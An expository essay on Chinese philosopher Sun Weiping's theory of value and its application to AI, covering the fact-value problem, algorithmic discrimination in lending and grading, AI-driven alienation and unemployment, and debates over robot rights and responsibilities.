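# Sun Weiping's Value-Philosophy Approach to Artificial Intelligence

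## Sun Weiping's theory of value: facts, values and the human subject

Sun Weiping is a Chinese philosopher of value and a professor at Shanghai University. His first field is axiology, the general study of what value is, how it arises and how people judge it, which includes ethics. Chongqing University, in *The 49th Red Rock Lecture Series* (2024), credits him with 15 monographs. Before his present post he edited the journal *World Philosophy* and was second in charge of the philosophy institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. One of his books is titled *事实与价值* (Fact and Value), after a problem philosophers have discussed since the eighteenth century. His articles on artificial intelligence are more recent than the theory of value behind them. In May 2023 Shanghai University's newsletter *半月志* (2023) announced an article by Sun on new relations between humans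 and machines. In 2024 he published *Algorithmic Discrimination and Social Justice from the Perspective of Value Philosophy*, where he denies that algorithms are "value-neutral", and a 2025 issue of *半月志* lists a further article on what drives society in the "intelligent age".

### The step from "is" to "ought"

The University of Hong Kong's *Module* on values, a page for students, describes the same knife in two sentences, "This is a sharp knife" and "This knife is a very useful kitchen tool." Pressing the blade against a tomato settles whether the knife is sharp, but whether it is useful also depends on somebody wanting to cut something. The page also pairs "Sam lied" with "It was wrong for Sam to lie", and here it is much less clear what one would have to add to the fact that Sam lied.

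David Hume raised the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals slide from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without ever explaining the step. Pomona College's *The Fact-Value Distinction* (2022) summarises Hume's own view as being that values are products of our passions, meaning our desires, and so come from us rather than from the world. Scholars dispute how much he meant the passage on "is" and "ought" to forbid. The British philosopher R. M. Hare read it as a law of inference that bars any moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Liu (2011), in *“休谟法则”刍论* (Remarks on "Hume's Law"), reports that many later ethicists think Hume was pointing out a leap in thought, not laying down a rule of logic. If they are right, the task is to explain how people make the leap and when they make it well.

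Sun took up that task early. Yang, Chen and Jiang (2009), in *“休谟问题”的价值困境及其当代解答* (The Value Dilemma of "Hume's Problem" and Its Contemporary Answer), quote a 1997 article in which he says ethics cannot avoid working out how facts relate to values and how anyone derives a value judgment. They argue that philosophers who say no "ought" follows from an "is" demand an inference that is valid by its form alone and holds for everybody without exception, while keeping the reasoner's own purposes, interests, needs and feelings out of the premises. Yang and colleagues agree that under these conditions the description of an object will never tell anyone what to do, but they reject the conditions. *作为实践反思范式的价值哲学* (Value Philosophy as a Paradigm of Practical Reflection) similarly criticizes Hume for treating a human being as an isolated knower.

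The Marxist alternative, which Sun shares, starts from practice, the purposeful social activity by which people change the world and themselves. Because this activity is purposeful, people engaged in it already want something.

### An object, a subject and what people do

Sun set out his conception of value for English readers in "Value and Time", a chapter of *Values of Our Times*, which Li Deshun edited in 2013. His thesis there is that value is historical and that no "super-historical" value exists. He gives several examples but no one-line definition, so the account below reconstructs his conception from the thesis and the examples.

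Sun says that the bow was indispensable in the age of broadsword and lance because it could kill from far off. Firearms then replaced it, and the bow is now sports equipment. An old bow in good repair still shoots as far as it ever did, so its properties are a condition of its value but cannot be the whole of it.

The missing part is the value subject, the person, group or humanity as a whole for whom something is good or bad and who does the valuing. Sun attributes changes in value to the "concrete historic subject", whose purposes, needs and abilities differ from one period to the next. Needs and properties alone don't fully explain a thing's value. When the bow lost its value, soldiers still needed to strike at a distance, but they had acquired a better way of doing it. Similarly, the abacus became almost useless once people had calculators, and rare ores were ignored either because no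 industry needed them or because nobody could smelt them. The value of a thing therefore depends on what a subject is trying to do and on what else that subject is able to do, both of which belong to practice.

Practice also changes the two sides it connects. Sun describes the world as undergoing "humanization" while people cultivate and improve themselves by working on it. A tool stores the labour and ideas of earlier generations, its makers design it for present needs, and it opens possibilities that nobody had wanted before. Past activity can also leave "negative value", such as polluted air and scarce drinking water, to people who had no part in it. Sun therefore insists on considering value over time, because needs change and objects cannot be checked against them once and for all.

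In his introduction to the 2013 volume, Li defines value as the significance of an object to a subject, a formula that readers may associate with this school. Li teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law and also wrote *Value Theory: A Research into Subjectivity* (2014). He treats "subject" and "object" as positions within an activity and rejects dividing the universe into humans, who are always subjects, and nature, which is always an object. He concludes that there is one truth but many values, because there are many subjects. Sun agrees that there are many values. He rejects any "truth of value" that would hold regardless of subject, time and place, and suspects that people who promote one are passing off their own interests as truth. His addition to Li's scheme is mostly the history.

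The scheme is easy to oversimplify. In the same volume, Meitang Sun, a different philosopher with the same surname, criticises colleagues who reduce value to an object's properties meeting a subject's needs. He argues that they treat subject and object as finished things, when value arises from their continuing interaction. Worse, they apply the formula to people, which reduces a person's worth to usefulness to others. He cites the slogan "human value lies in dedication" as the result. In his view, this turns human value upside down, since its content is dignity and basic rights.

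Lu (2017), in *再论马克思的“价值定义”与马克思主义价值哲学之重建* (Marx's "Definition of Value" Revisited and the Reconstruction of Marxist Value Philosophy), wants to discard the formula altogether. Lu argues that when Marx wrote about things satisfying human needs, he was stating a view he opposed. For Lu, the usefulness of things is a matter for natural science and technology, and value in philosophy should mean a social relation between people, based on the labour theory of *Capital*. This objection does not show that "Value and Time" confuses the philosophical and economic senses of value, since Sun separately mentions there that the value of a commodity "in economic sense" is labour time. But it does expose a gap in the formula, because a relation between one subject and one object leaves out other people, and most questions of justice involve more than one person.

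### Who can be a subject

*Zhutixing*, translated here as "subjectivity", refers to the standing and capacity of a subject who acts, values and decides, rather than to the private feeling that the English word usually suggests. Li puts rights and obligations at its core, so he refuses to count nature or wildlife as subjects. He asks how wild animals could help negotiate duties to protect the environment, and worries that whoever claimed to represent them would gain a privilege over other people. Sun draws a similar line. In his view, animals follow instinct and live by the "measure of matter", while people also apply the "measure of human beings", which includes aesthetic standards and ideals for the future.

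This leaves a difficulty in the theory. A being can be better or worse off without valuing things or answering for its choices. Dirty water is bad for a deer, though the deer makes no judgments and has no obligations. A newborn child is in much the same position, and a theory of human value can hardly exclude the child. Li's answer to the deer case rests on responsibility, while the examples of bows and ores rest on needs and purposes.

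Sun's remarks on the telephone show how much he expects of a subject. He notes that some people complain that inventions meant to save time end up wasting it, as when cheap calls multiply until the telephone becomes a "time killer". He finds the complaint illogical because people control the technology, and the subject decides whether and how to use it. This view is more relaxed than the one in his 2024 article, where he describes algorithms as having a "value load" of their own.

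### Why value is not simply taste

Even if things are valuable only to somebody, "this is good" doesn't just mean "I like this". Suppose a child has a severe peanut allergy and the child's sister does not. Peanuts are dangerous to the child and nourishing to the sister, so their value differs with the subject. But the allergic child may love the taste, and that doesn't make the peanuts safe. Whether something suits a subject's needs depends on the subject and the thing, and the subject can be wrong about it.

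Chinese writers usually mark the point by separating value from evaluation. Yu (2010), in *价值四论* (Four Theses on Value), lists the difference between objective value relations and subjective value judgments as one of four basic clarifications. Sun relies on the same distinction without much comment. He says that some newly exploited materials had no value in earlier times, while others had value that people neglected. If value were liking, the neglected materials would have had no value, because nobody liked them. He also scolds people who spend their leisure on soap operas for wasting their lives, even though they presumably enjoy the shows.

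The distinction is not enough, however, to explain the soap opera example. Harm from peanuts can be established medically, but there is no comparable way to establish that an evening of television is a loss to the person who chose it. Sun judges it against an ideal he takes from Marx, "free and comprehensive development" through the use of free time. Some of what he counts as value also rests on how people feel, such as the moments of love at first sight or happy childhood that he says become "eternal" for those who remember them. His account therefore leaves room for taste and, in cases like the soap operas that fall between medical harm and personal feeling, for disagreement about what a good life consists of.

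### Does a need create an obligation?

Even if anyone can check the fact that a thing would meet somebody's need, it does not seem to follow that anyone ought to provide it. A burglar, for example, needs a quiet street. Sun's own chapter supplies a more serious case. Following Marx, he describes capitalists as living off the theft of other people's labour time and as moving factories to poorer countries where an hour of work costs less. The long, cheap working day serves the owner's purposes and consumes the worker's life, so it has positive value for one subject and negative value for the other. The theory of value as described so far goes no further than this, but Sun also calls the arrangement exploitation.

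A 2007 article quoted by Yang and colleagues suggests how Sun would defend the further step. In it, he distinguishes the ways people derive value judgments from factual ones in practice. In his account, people begin with intuitive judgment, go on to trial and error, and arrive at deliberate, scientific derivation. Each stage reflects a higher degree of freedom and self-awareness in the subject. In an invented example, a traveller spits out a bitter root. Later, her village finds by experiment that long soaking makes it edible. Eventually a laboratory identifies the toxin, and the village can say exactly how people ought to prepare the root and why. At every stage, people move from a fact to an "ought" without feeling that they have broken a law of logic.

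They have not broken one, because the wish to eat without falling ill was among the premises all along. Qian (2009), in *On truth as the source of good*, explains that a factual judgment involves a judge and an object, and its truth depends on the object alone. A value judgment also involves a criterion outside the object, and it is about how well the object meets that criterion. Sun's subject, with its needs and purposes, can serve as the criterion. Qian goes further and holds that the criterion is itself ultimately a fact, so "ought" does come from "is". But he acknowledges that criteria can conflict. In his example, a man ought not to lie to his girlfriend because he promised never to, but he also ought to lie because it will make her happier. Each judgment is sound by its own criterion, and Qian admits that two people using these different criteria would have no common ground for settling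 the conflict.

The owner and the worker are in the same position, and the reply from practice helps less here. Experience can show that a purpose is unachievable, or that pursuing it destroys something else the person cares about, but it can show that a purpose is worth having only if one measures it against some other purpose. Yang and colleagues concede much of this when they write that success does not prove a practice reasonable, and that one must look at its overall and long-term effects on society and humanity. Their advice is sensible, but it already assumes that the good of humanity is the standard.

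The reply's second argument concerns facts themselves. Yang and colleagues attribute to Sun's 2007 article the view that external things become facts only once they enter the range of human activity. If every fact is already a fact for some subject, the gap between fact and value looks smaller. This inference seems hasty. Human interests influence which facts people look for, but the chemistry of a rare ore was the same before anyone could smelt it, and knowing that chemistry does not commit anyone to opening a mine.

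Sun's best resource is his remark about humanity as a whole. Although he rejects timeless values, he allows that whatever sustains the survival and development of the human species has "eternal" value for it, provided we keep the particular subject in view. His example of protecting the environment works well because nearly everyone's needs overlap there. Li makes the general point that values converge to the extent that subjects do. In the factory, needs do not overlap in this way. Sun sides with the worker because he expects history to abolish class antagonism and give everyone free time, and because he thinks it should. He shows the same commitment in 2024, when he calls it essential to give all people the status of value subjects. The word "all" adds a moral demand that is not in his definition of value, since a slave-owner could use that definition equally well to take stock of an estate.

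Non-Marxist philosophers face this difficulty too. Luo (2009), in *從價值到規範* (From Value to Norm), examines environmental philosophers who try to show that animals or ecosystems have value independent of human judgment and then infer a direct duty to protect them. She concludes that this strategy has not succeeded and cannot. The view she criticizes is nearly the opposite of Sun's, since he ties value to human subjects, but he also has to derive duties from values.

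A defender of Sun could say that the demand to count everyone is itself a product of practice, won in struggles against slavery and exploitation. That is plausible as history, and it explains why the demand now seems obvious to so many people. But an owner who remains unmoved can still ask what mistake he is making. Sun cannot reply that the owner has overlooked a truth that binds every subject, because Sun has ruled out such truths. He can reply, correctly, that nobody who leaves out the workers speaks for humanity, but this will persuade the owner only if the owner cares about speaking for humanity.

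## Why algorithms raise questions of value

In his 2024 article on algorithmic discrimination, Sun applies his theory to software that makes or guides decisions about people. Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, mentions courts that use a system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and car insurers that use algorithms to set what a driver pays. Algorithmic discrimination is unjust unequal treatment that arises from the data, design or use of such a system. The definition includes "unjust" because an insurer that charges reckless drivers more also treats people unequally. Anyone who wants to prevent algorithmic discrimination must therefore ask whose interests count and how much, which is the question the factory owner left open.

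### Why Sun denies that algorithms are neutral

The view Sun opposes is appealing because a program applies the same steps to everyone and has no personal ties to any of them. If the results are unfair, the fault seems to lie with bad data or bad users. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, examines the claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased and finds that it depends on what "algorithms themselves" are and which of several meanings of "bias" is intended. For example, a procedure for sorting a list from highest to lowest favours nobody when considered apart from any use.

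Sun defines algorithms broadly, as mechanisms and programs that run on data to solve problems and complete tasks. Because every task is someone's and someone has to choose the data, this definition almost rules out neutrality. An opponent could reply that Sun has merely widened the meaning of the word. But loan applicants deal with a particular program that a bank runs for its own purposes, rather than a bare sorting procedure, and the neutrality of that program is what matters to them. In Sun's theory, its output can be good for one value subject and bad for another.

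### Where values enter

The abstract of Sun's article lists five points where discrimination can arise. The lending examples used here to explain them are not his.

One reason is the designer's standpoint. Suppose a bank asks its programmers to find "good customers". They could rank people by how reliably they repay or by how much they earn the bank, and the second ranking may put customers who pay late and run up fees near the top. Either way, the programmers choose what to predict from the bank's point of view, and they need not dislike anyone to do so.

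Sun mentions both the source of data and its accuracy, and there can be a problem with one but not the other. A mistyped income makes a record inaccurate, but records can also mislead when every entry is correct. For example, a bank that refused to lend in one district for decades has hardly any records of people there repaying loans. Gu and Guo (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* (The Public Governance of Algorithmic Bias), list poor representation of particular social groups and high rates of misidentification among the problems that algorithmic decisions produce.

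Sun also speaks of a "value load" and "value selection" intrinsic to algorithms. A lender's cut-off score illustrates what this could mean. Suppose the lender gains 10 when a borrower repays and loses 50 when a borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of repayment, lending is profitable on average when 10*p* > 50(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 5/6, or about 83 percent. Now suppose a loan is worth 40 to a borrower who can repay it, and the lender counts this benefit too. The condition becomes 50*p* > 50(1 − *p*), and the cut-off falls to 50 percent. The lender would refuse an applicant with a 70 percent chance of repaying in the first case and approve the same applicant in the second. The data and predictions are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the lender counts the borrower's gain.

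A similar case arose in England in 2020, after the pandemic stopped school-leaving exams. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that set most grades from teachers' rankings of their pupils and each school's past results. A bright pupil at a school with a weak record could be marked down because earlier pupils had done poorly, even if the school's records were accurate. Pupils in very small classes kept the grades their teachers proposed, which helped private schools because they have more such classes. Stinson counts this among the cases in which the algorithm itself was a source of bias.

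Sun's five points also include the conduct of people who act on an algorithm's results. An article on Chinese regulation, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "big data swindling" among the problems that lawmakers have tried to address. The term refers to companies using customers' records to charge some of them, often the loyal ones, more than others for the same thing. A company that estimates what each customer can afford could instead use that estimate to offer discounts to the poor.

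Sun's fifth and last point, the "independent evaluation and decision-making" of intelligent systems, is harder to reconcile with his theory, in which valuing belongs to human subjects. *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, an article in the same issue of *Frontiers of Philosophy in China* (2024, Vol. 19, No. 4), denies that robots are true ethical subjects and assigns full responsibility to humans. Sun's point is compatible with this view if "evaluation" means scoring that no person has reviewed case by case. Suppose a lending program retrains itself on its own results. Once it has refused everyone in a district, it receives no repayments from there that could correct its scores. *从算法分析看人工智能的价值非中立性及其应对* (The Value Non-neutrality of Artificial Intelligence), a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China, also gives the reinforcement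 of bias through decisions as one of three reasons for denying neutrality, along with the social character of data and the preferences in algorithms.

Xu Meng, in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, thinks that critics of this kind ask too much of technology. In Xu's view, dependence on data, bias and opacity are inherent technical defects of machine learning, not the result of a lack of ethical care, so people should discuss them first as "pre-ethical" technical problems. This is a fair warning against assuming that someone is at fault for every bad result, but it doesn't show that algorithms are value-neutral. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, treat bias as deviation from a standard, and somebody has to choose the standard before anyone can call a deviation a defect. Even if a defect is unavoidable, people still decide whether to use the program on loan applicants.

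### How it differs from familiar discrimination

Sun calls algorithmic discrimination "more extensive, diversified, accurate, targeted, concealed, and 'cunning'" than familiar social discrimination. Lending illustrates what he could mean by most of these terms. A biased program affects every branch that runs it, rather than the single branch a prejudiced loan officer would affect. It can also disadvantage groups that have no name, such as people who fill in forms at three in the morning. The discrimination is not stated openly, and postcodes and surnames may still indicate ethnicity after the bank removes it from the data. "Cunning" has to be a metaphor, since none of this requires a plan.

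Concealment seems the most doubtful item. An investigator with access to a program can submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, whereas a loan officer may remember the first application. The secrecy often comes from the company that refuses access. There is some evidence, however, that people react less strongly to discrimination when a machine carries it out. *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports this difference in a series of experiments and traces it to the belief that algorithms lack free will. The desire to punish was stronger when the algorithm was more humanlike. If the same holds outside experiments, a bank may face less anger over a program's discriminatory refusals than over an officer's.

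Mao and Guo argue in *Towards algorithmic justice* that algorithmic discrimination is not a new form of inequality. They trace it to the legacy of past discrimination, structural obstacles to correcting algorithms, biased values that slip into them, and the pursuit of profit from the technology. Sun could accept this, because his comparison concerns how the discrimination works rather than where it comes from. But if Mao and Guo are right, a bank could fix its program completely and still leave most of the cause in place.

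"Accurate" is the oddest word in Sun's list, because people usually object to discrimination for misjudging individuals, such as when a reliable borrower is treated as unreliable because of her surname. It is harder to say what would be wrong with a program that discriminated without making such mistakes.

### Two hundred loan applicants

The following example is invented and does not come from Sun. Two groups each contain 100 loan applicants. In the first group 60 would repay, and in the second 30 would. A perfect predictor knows who they are, so it approves 60 and 30. Someone objects to the gap and proposes approving 45 in each group. The bank would still make 90 loans, but it would now refuse 15 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 15 people in the second who would default. It could also equalise the groups at some other level:

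| Approved in first and second group | Refused, though they would repay | Approved, though they would default |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 and 45 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 and 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 30 |

The case for 60 and 30 is that everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to. Under the 45–45 rule, 15 people in the first group could complain that they would have got a loan if they had belonged to the second. Loans may also harm the 15 people who default, leaving them with debts and a ruined credit record. Wanting a loan doesn't make it good for them, just as loving peanuts doesn't make them good for the allergic child.

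The case for 45 and 45 depends on why the second figure is 30. If employers have long underpaid the second group and banks refused their parents mortgages, the low repayment rate is partly a result of that treatment. The perfect predictor then perpetuates the disadvantage, because people who get loans buy houses and start firms while the others do not. If people in the second group have simply asked for much larger loans relative to their incomes, the case is much weaker. Both histories can produce the same 60 and 30, so we cannot tell from the figures which rule is just. Even someone who insists on equal approval rates has three rows of the table to choose from.

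The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes more generally that an algorithm can succeed at its task to varying degrees while it remains unclear what would make it fair. Here the predictor succeeds completely, but what would make it fair is still just as unclear.

### Three remedies and an objection

Sun proposes to establish all people as value subjects, "embed" the values of justice in algorithms, and set up "dynamic" evaluation and supervision. An obvious objection is that nobody can embed justice in an algorithm, or check for it, without first defining it.

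Giving everyone the status of a value subject would at least mean treating applicants as more than material for a score. The danger, as Sun describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022), is that people become the "vassals" of intelligent technology. In *Publicity of Algorithms and Its Realization in Algorithmic Governance*, Zhang offers one way to put that status into practice, by letting many different parties help design the algorithms that government uses. If a bank did the same, borrowers from both groups would help choose between a cut-off of 83 percent and one of 50. This would probably change some decisions, but it would not settle the loan case, because people who count everyone's interests can still disagree about 60–30 and 45–45, and the two groups may well vote for different rules.

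Engineers already have methods for embedding values in technology. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) discusses one that people can use both to criticise the values in existing technology and to build new technology around values they want. In the loan example, the bank keeps the total at 90 loans, starting with 60 for the first group and 30 for the second. Each time it moves one loan from the first group to the second, the gap in approval rates shrinks by two percentage points, one more person who would repay goes without a loan, and one more loan ends in default. After 15 moves the gap is zero. A programmer can easily make the system stop after any number of moves from 0 to 15, but somebody has to choose that number.

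Moral theory does not readily supply it. In *算法设计的伦理反思* (Ethical Reflections on Algorithm Design), a set of articles in a Chinese journal, the editors see the tensions within human morality as an obstacle to building ethical algorithms. Xu Yingjin (2022) argues in *边沁、罗尔斯与分配正义的算法化研究* (Bentham, Rawls and the Algorithmization of Distributive Justice) that neither Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism nor John Rawls's theory of justice gives programmers enough guidance to fully automate the distribution of society's resources. The loan example suggests why. A follower of Bentham, who wants the greatest total happiness, would normally prefer 15 repaid loans to 15 defaults. But a failed business may have trained five people before it closed, and someone has to assign a number to that benefit. Rawls wanted institutions that leave the worst-off as well off as possible, but a bank's data contains nothing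 about schools or about people too poor to apply. Xu's argument concerns full automation, however, which is more than Sun asks for. Xu welcomes the result because it leaves human beings a role in social decisions.

The objection also applies to supervision. An inspector who compares approval rates will reject the 60–30 rule, while one who checks whether people who would repay get loans will accept it and reject 45–45, which gives loans to only 75 percent of those people in the first group but all of them in the second. COMPAS led to a real dispute of this kind. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the system had rated about 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not. The company that made it replied that a given score meant much the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.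 Both sides had a point, and researchers have since proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect prediction cannot be equally reliable for both and also make each kind of error equally often in both.

Law can leave the same gap. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 forbids "unreasonable" differences in prices and other terms when companies use automated decisions, but someone must still judge which differences are unreasonable. Gu and Guo find that existing efforts by government, business and society against algorithmic bias are limited in breadth, depth and durability. They want the three to work together, with the state coordinating more and relying less on orders alone.

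Sun's theory suggests a reply to the objection, though this is a reconstruction. If no standard of value holds for all times, nobody could write a final definition of justice in advance, and it is unreasonable to demand one. The affected people would agree on a provisional rule, engineers would build it into the algorithm, and supervisors would report whom it affected and how, so that people could revise it. That would explain why Sun asks for supervision to be "dynamic". The reply works well against a demand for a permanent definition, but it helps the bank less, because the bank has to use some rule now and owes a reason to the 15 people it turns away.

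The objection also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a lending program rejects every applicant with a certain surname, including those who would repay, and accepts riskier applicants with other surnames. Supporters of 60–30 and supporters of 45–45 can both condemn it, for different reasons, and a bank can forbid it without waiting for them to agree about the rest.

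## Whether humans remain the subject: alienation, work and robots

A loan applicant whom a program unfairly rejects is still a value subject and can object. Before he wrote about algorithms, Sun had described a larger danger, that people could no longer be the ones who decide. In his 2022 paper on "new alienation", which has the same title as a Chinese article he published in 2020, Sun writes that AI is developing into an "external alien force".

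### From Marx's factory to the intelligent society

Alienation is the process by which something people have made comes to have power over them. Karl Marx described it in manuscripts he wrote in 1844. A weaver in a cotton mill, for example, makes cloth that belongs to the mill owner, and the more she makes, the more power his wealth gives him over her. She works only to earn a living, at a pace somebody else sets, so the work is as foreign to her as the cloth. Marx held that free, purposeful work is distinctive of human life, and he concluded that working in the mill also alienates the weaver from her own nature and from other people. He and Friedrich Engels traced alienation to private property and the division of labour, as Wang Shuixing (2021) recalls in *“软工作”兴起* (The Rise of "Soft Work").

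Sun thinks intelligent technology now supports the whole of society and dominates people, openly or covertly, until they become its "slaves". Unlike a factory weaver, someone who needs an app to see a doctor, collect wages and board a train (the example is not Sun's) has no owner to name and no shift that ends. They may not feel dominated, because each app is convenient.

This view is very different from the one in "Value and Time", where Sun dismissed complaints about the telephone because the subject decides whether to use it. A person can choose not to answer a telephone, but can't alone make hospitals and employers keep accepting paper. The two views are consistent if the subject who controls technology is society as a whole. But society would then have to be able to act as one, which the factory owner and his workers could not do.

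Sun calls the new setting the "intelligent society". In *论作为新型技术社会形态的智能社会* (On the Intelligent Society as a New Form of Technological Society), Sun (2024) defines it as the society that forms when information and intelligent technologies spread through the economy, politics and culture and an "intelligent paradigm" reshapes them. He contrasts it with hunting and fishing, agricultural and industrial societies, and lists its basic features as digitalisation, virtualisation, intelligence and the cooperation or merging of humans and machines. He is dividing history by technology, whereas Marxists more often divide it by who owns the means of production, into feudal, capitalist and socialist societies. The difference matters because if the technology itself causes alienation, changing who owns it may not end the alienation.

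### People nobody needs to exploit

The 2022 paper also predicts that intelligent systems will keep replacing human work. The "digital poor" will then lose the opportunities and value that labour offers and be excluded from the global economy, leaving their existence "empty and absurd".

Sun developed the point in a lecture on 17 April 2024. According to the university's account, *"Labor" of Intelligent Systems and Its Social Consequences* (2024), he said that intelligent systems advance by entirely different rules from the evolution of species and the growth of human labour capacity. He compared the domain, attitude and status of the systems' labour, and cited poetry and music as evidence that they can be creative and act as primary agents in producing culture. He predicted that automation and industrial upgrading will inevitably cause a surge in structural unemployment, which lasts because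 the economy no longer needs the work people can do.

Sun Weiping counted those who are "less exploitable" among the people AI will push to the margins. Factory workers could strike because the owner needed their hours. A worker replaced by a machine loses that power, because the owner now has a better way to meet the same needs. If people's worth lay in their usefulness to others, as in the slogan Meitang Sun attacked, there would be no case left to make for her. Sun Weiping asked his audience to recognise the value and rights of labour, but this helps her only if she keeps those rights without a job.

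Two studies from 2025 found limited effects on workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP, up to July 2025, to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen by 13 percent relative to the less exposed ones since late 2022, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

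The two results can both be right, since a firm can stop hiring graduates without changing anything for its existing staff. Neither study covers systems released after mid-2025, so they don't test Sun's prediction about the longer run. But the American study raises a doubt about who will lose, because young software developers, who would not usually be counted among the digital poor, were among the hardest hit.

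In *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* (AI's Self-Learning Ability, Its Impact on Employment and Statutory Working Hours), Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect worse. They start from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks. In their model, machines take over some tasks, while new ones appear that people do better. When Bai and colleagues add AI's ability to learn by itself, the outlook for employment worsens, and unemployment and income polarisation may increase.

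An invented example suggests why self-learning could matter so much. Suppose people do 60 of an economy's tasks, and every ten years machines take over 10 of them while 10 new tasks appear. If people get all the new ones, they still have 60. If machines learn half of the new ones straight away, people have 55 after ten years and 50 after twenty.

Bai and colleagues propose planned cuts in legal working hours. If every task in the example takes the same amount of work, a 40-hour week would have to shrink to about 37 hours after ten years to keep everyone employed. Sun's lecture instead recommended reforming education to produce people who are attuned to social change and able to work alongside machines. Retraining helps less the faster machines learn the new tasks too. Shorter hours also seem closer to the ideal Sun took from Marx, in which people develop through free time, though somebody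 has to decide whether wages fall with hours.

### Is the trouble AI or its owners?

Wang Shuixing, who teaches Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University, rejects the idea of new alienation altogether. Wang (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* (AI and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence), cites Sun's 2020 article twice in passing. He first groups it with predictions of a "useless class" and the end of humanity as doomsday talk, though he allows that such warnings help people stay sober about technology. Later he calls new alienation a mere episode in the advance of history.

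Wang himself sees a benefit in the loss of work. In his view, AI takes over dull and exhausting jobs and leaves people the ones that need intuition, feeling and imagination, so they can work because they want to. He also considers the machines a human achievement, so when one does a person's job, he sees this as confirming human powers.

Wang argues that how a replaced weaver will support herself depends on the social system. Under capitalism she becomes surplus, while under socialism she gains time for science and art, so he sees capital as the alienating force. In *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*, he again distinguishes AI itself from its application. Liu Haijun (2021) similarly blames private ownership in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (The Civilizing Role of AI and the Paradox of Its Development). He thinks that AI greatly raises people's standing as subjects,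 but that its use for profit then enslaves them to things.

If a publicly owned company replaced a thousand clerks with machines but kept paying the clerks, it would keep them out of poverty. It might not end the domination Sun describes, because a public system can also make decisions that citizens can't understand or refuse. The clerks may also miss doing work that other people need. Wang would point them to creative work, but that answer holds only while such work still needs people, and Sun chose poetry and music as his examples because machines can now produce both.

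Wang concedes more than his title suggests, since he expects alienation to persist throughout the long transition to communism. He also extends Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists, adding that an "intelligent mill" will produce socialism and communism. Yet he says in the same article that AI will not remove alienation by itself, so much must depend on politics.

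Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度* (Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence), combine the two positions. They think AI creates the technical conditions for freeing labour but also produces new kinds of alienated labour, some of it hidden. Open-source communities, where programmers share their code, give workers a chance to regain control of their tools, but Liu and Li doubt that such cooperation can end capital's control of the technology, and they look to China's socialist system to do so.

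Sun's proposals address both causes. He wants to build an "ideal society" and wants human beings to evolve within an "ecological system" in which people and intelligent machines develop together. The goal is liberty and the all-round, free development of human beings, which Wang could accept as stated. "Joint evolution" is harder to interpret. Biological evolution takes thousands of generations while software updates take weeks, and Sun stressed in his lecture that the two follow different rules. The human half of the process must therefore consist mostly of education and new institutions, or else of technical changes to human bodies and minds. Such technical changes would further blur the line between human and machine, which Sun counts among the dangers.

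### Rights and duties for robots

That line is the remaining concern of the 2022 paper. Sun writes that intelligent robots challenge humanity's position as a conscious agent and make "What is man?" a pressing question again. In *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots*, Sun (2024) goes further, arguing that the autonomous behaviour of robots has "directly shaken the sole subject status of human beings", and that in some fields people and robots already compete, openly or not, over which is the subject and which governs. Robots may demand new "identities" and claim rights that people have kept for themselves, and they should then accept the accompanying responsibilities and obligations.

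The paper's abstract leaves open whether robots are subjects. It forecasts that robots may claim rights, but such claims could be unfounded. It ties duties to whatever identity and rights robots turn out to have. Sun asks for a thorough review of existing positions and for "revolutionary" new theory, and he expects the technology's many practical uses to help find a solution.

Li Jianhua (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, assigns full responsibility to humans because robots lack self-awareness and cannot explain their actions. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. On Li Jianhua's view, she can seek compensation from the people who designed, built or ran it. If the robot were responsible, it could pay her only if it owned something, so a duty to compensate would require a right to property. Without that right, holding the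 robot responsible would mainly protect the company.

Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* (Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?), argues from the concept of practice, on which Sun's theory of value also rests. Yuan finds that AI lacks three things practice requires. The first is a plan. Yuan recalls Marx's comparison of the bee with the architect, who pictures the house in his head before he builds it, and says that AI only carries out instructions. The second is creativity, since AI cannot create anything beyond what its algorithm allows. The third is awareness of what it is doing. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without knowing that it was playing Go. Yuan supports this last point with John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who reads no Chinese follows written rules for matching symbols, and people outside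 take his answers for a native speaker's.

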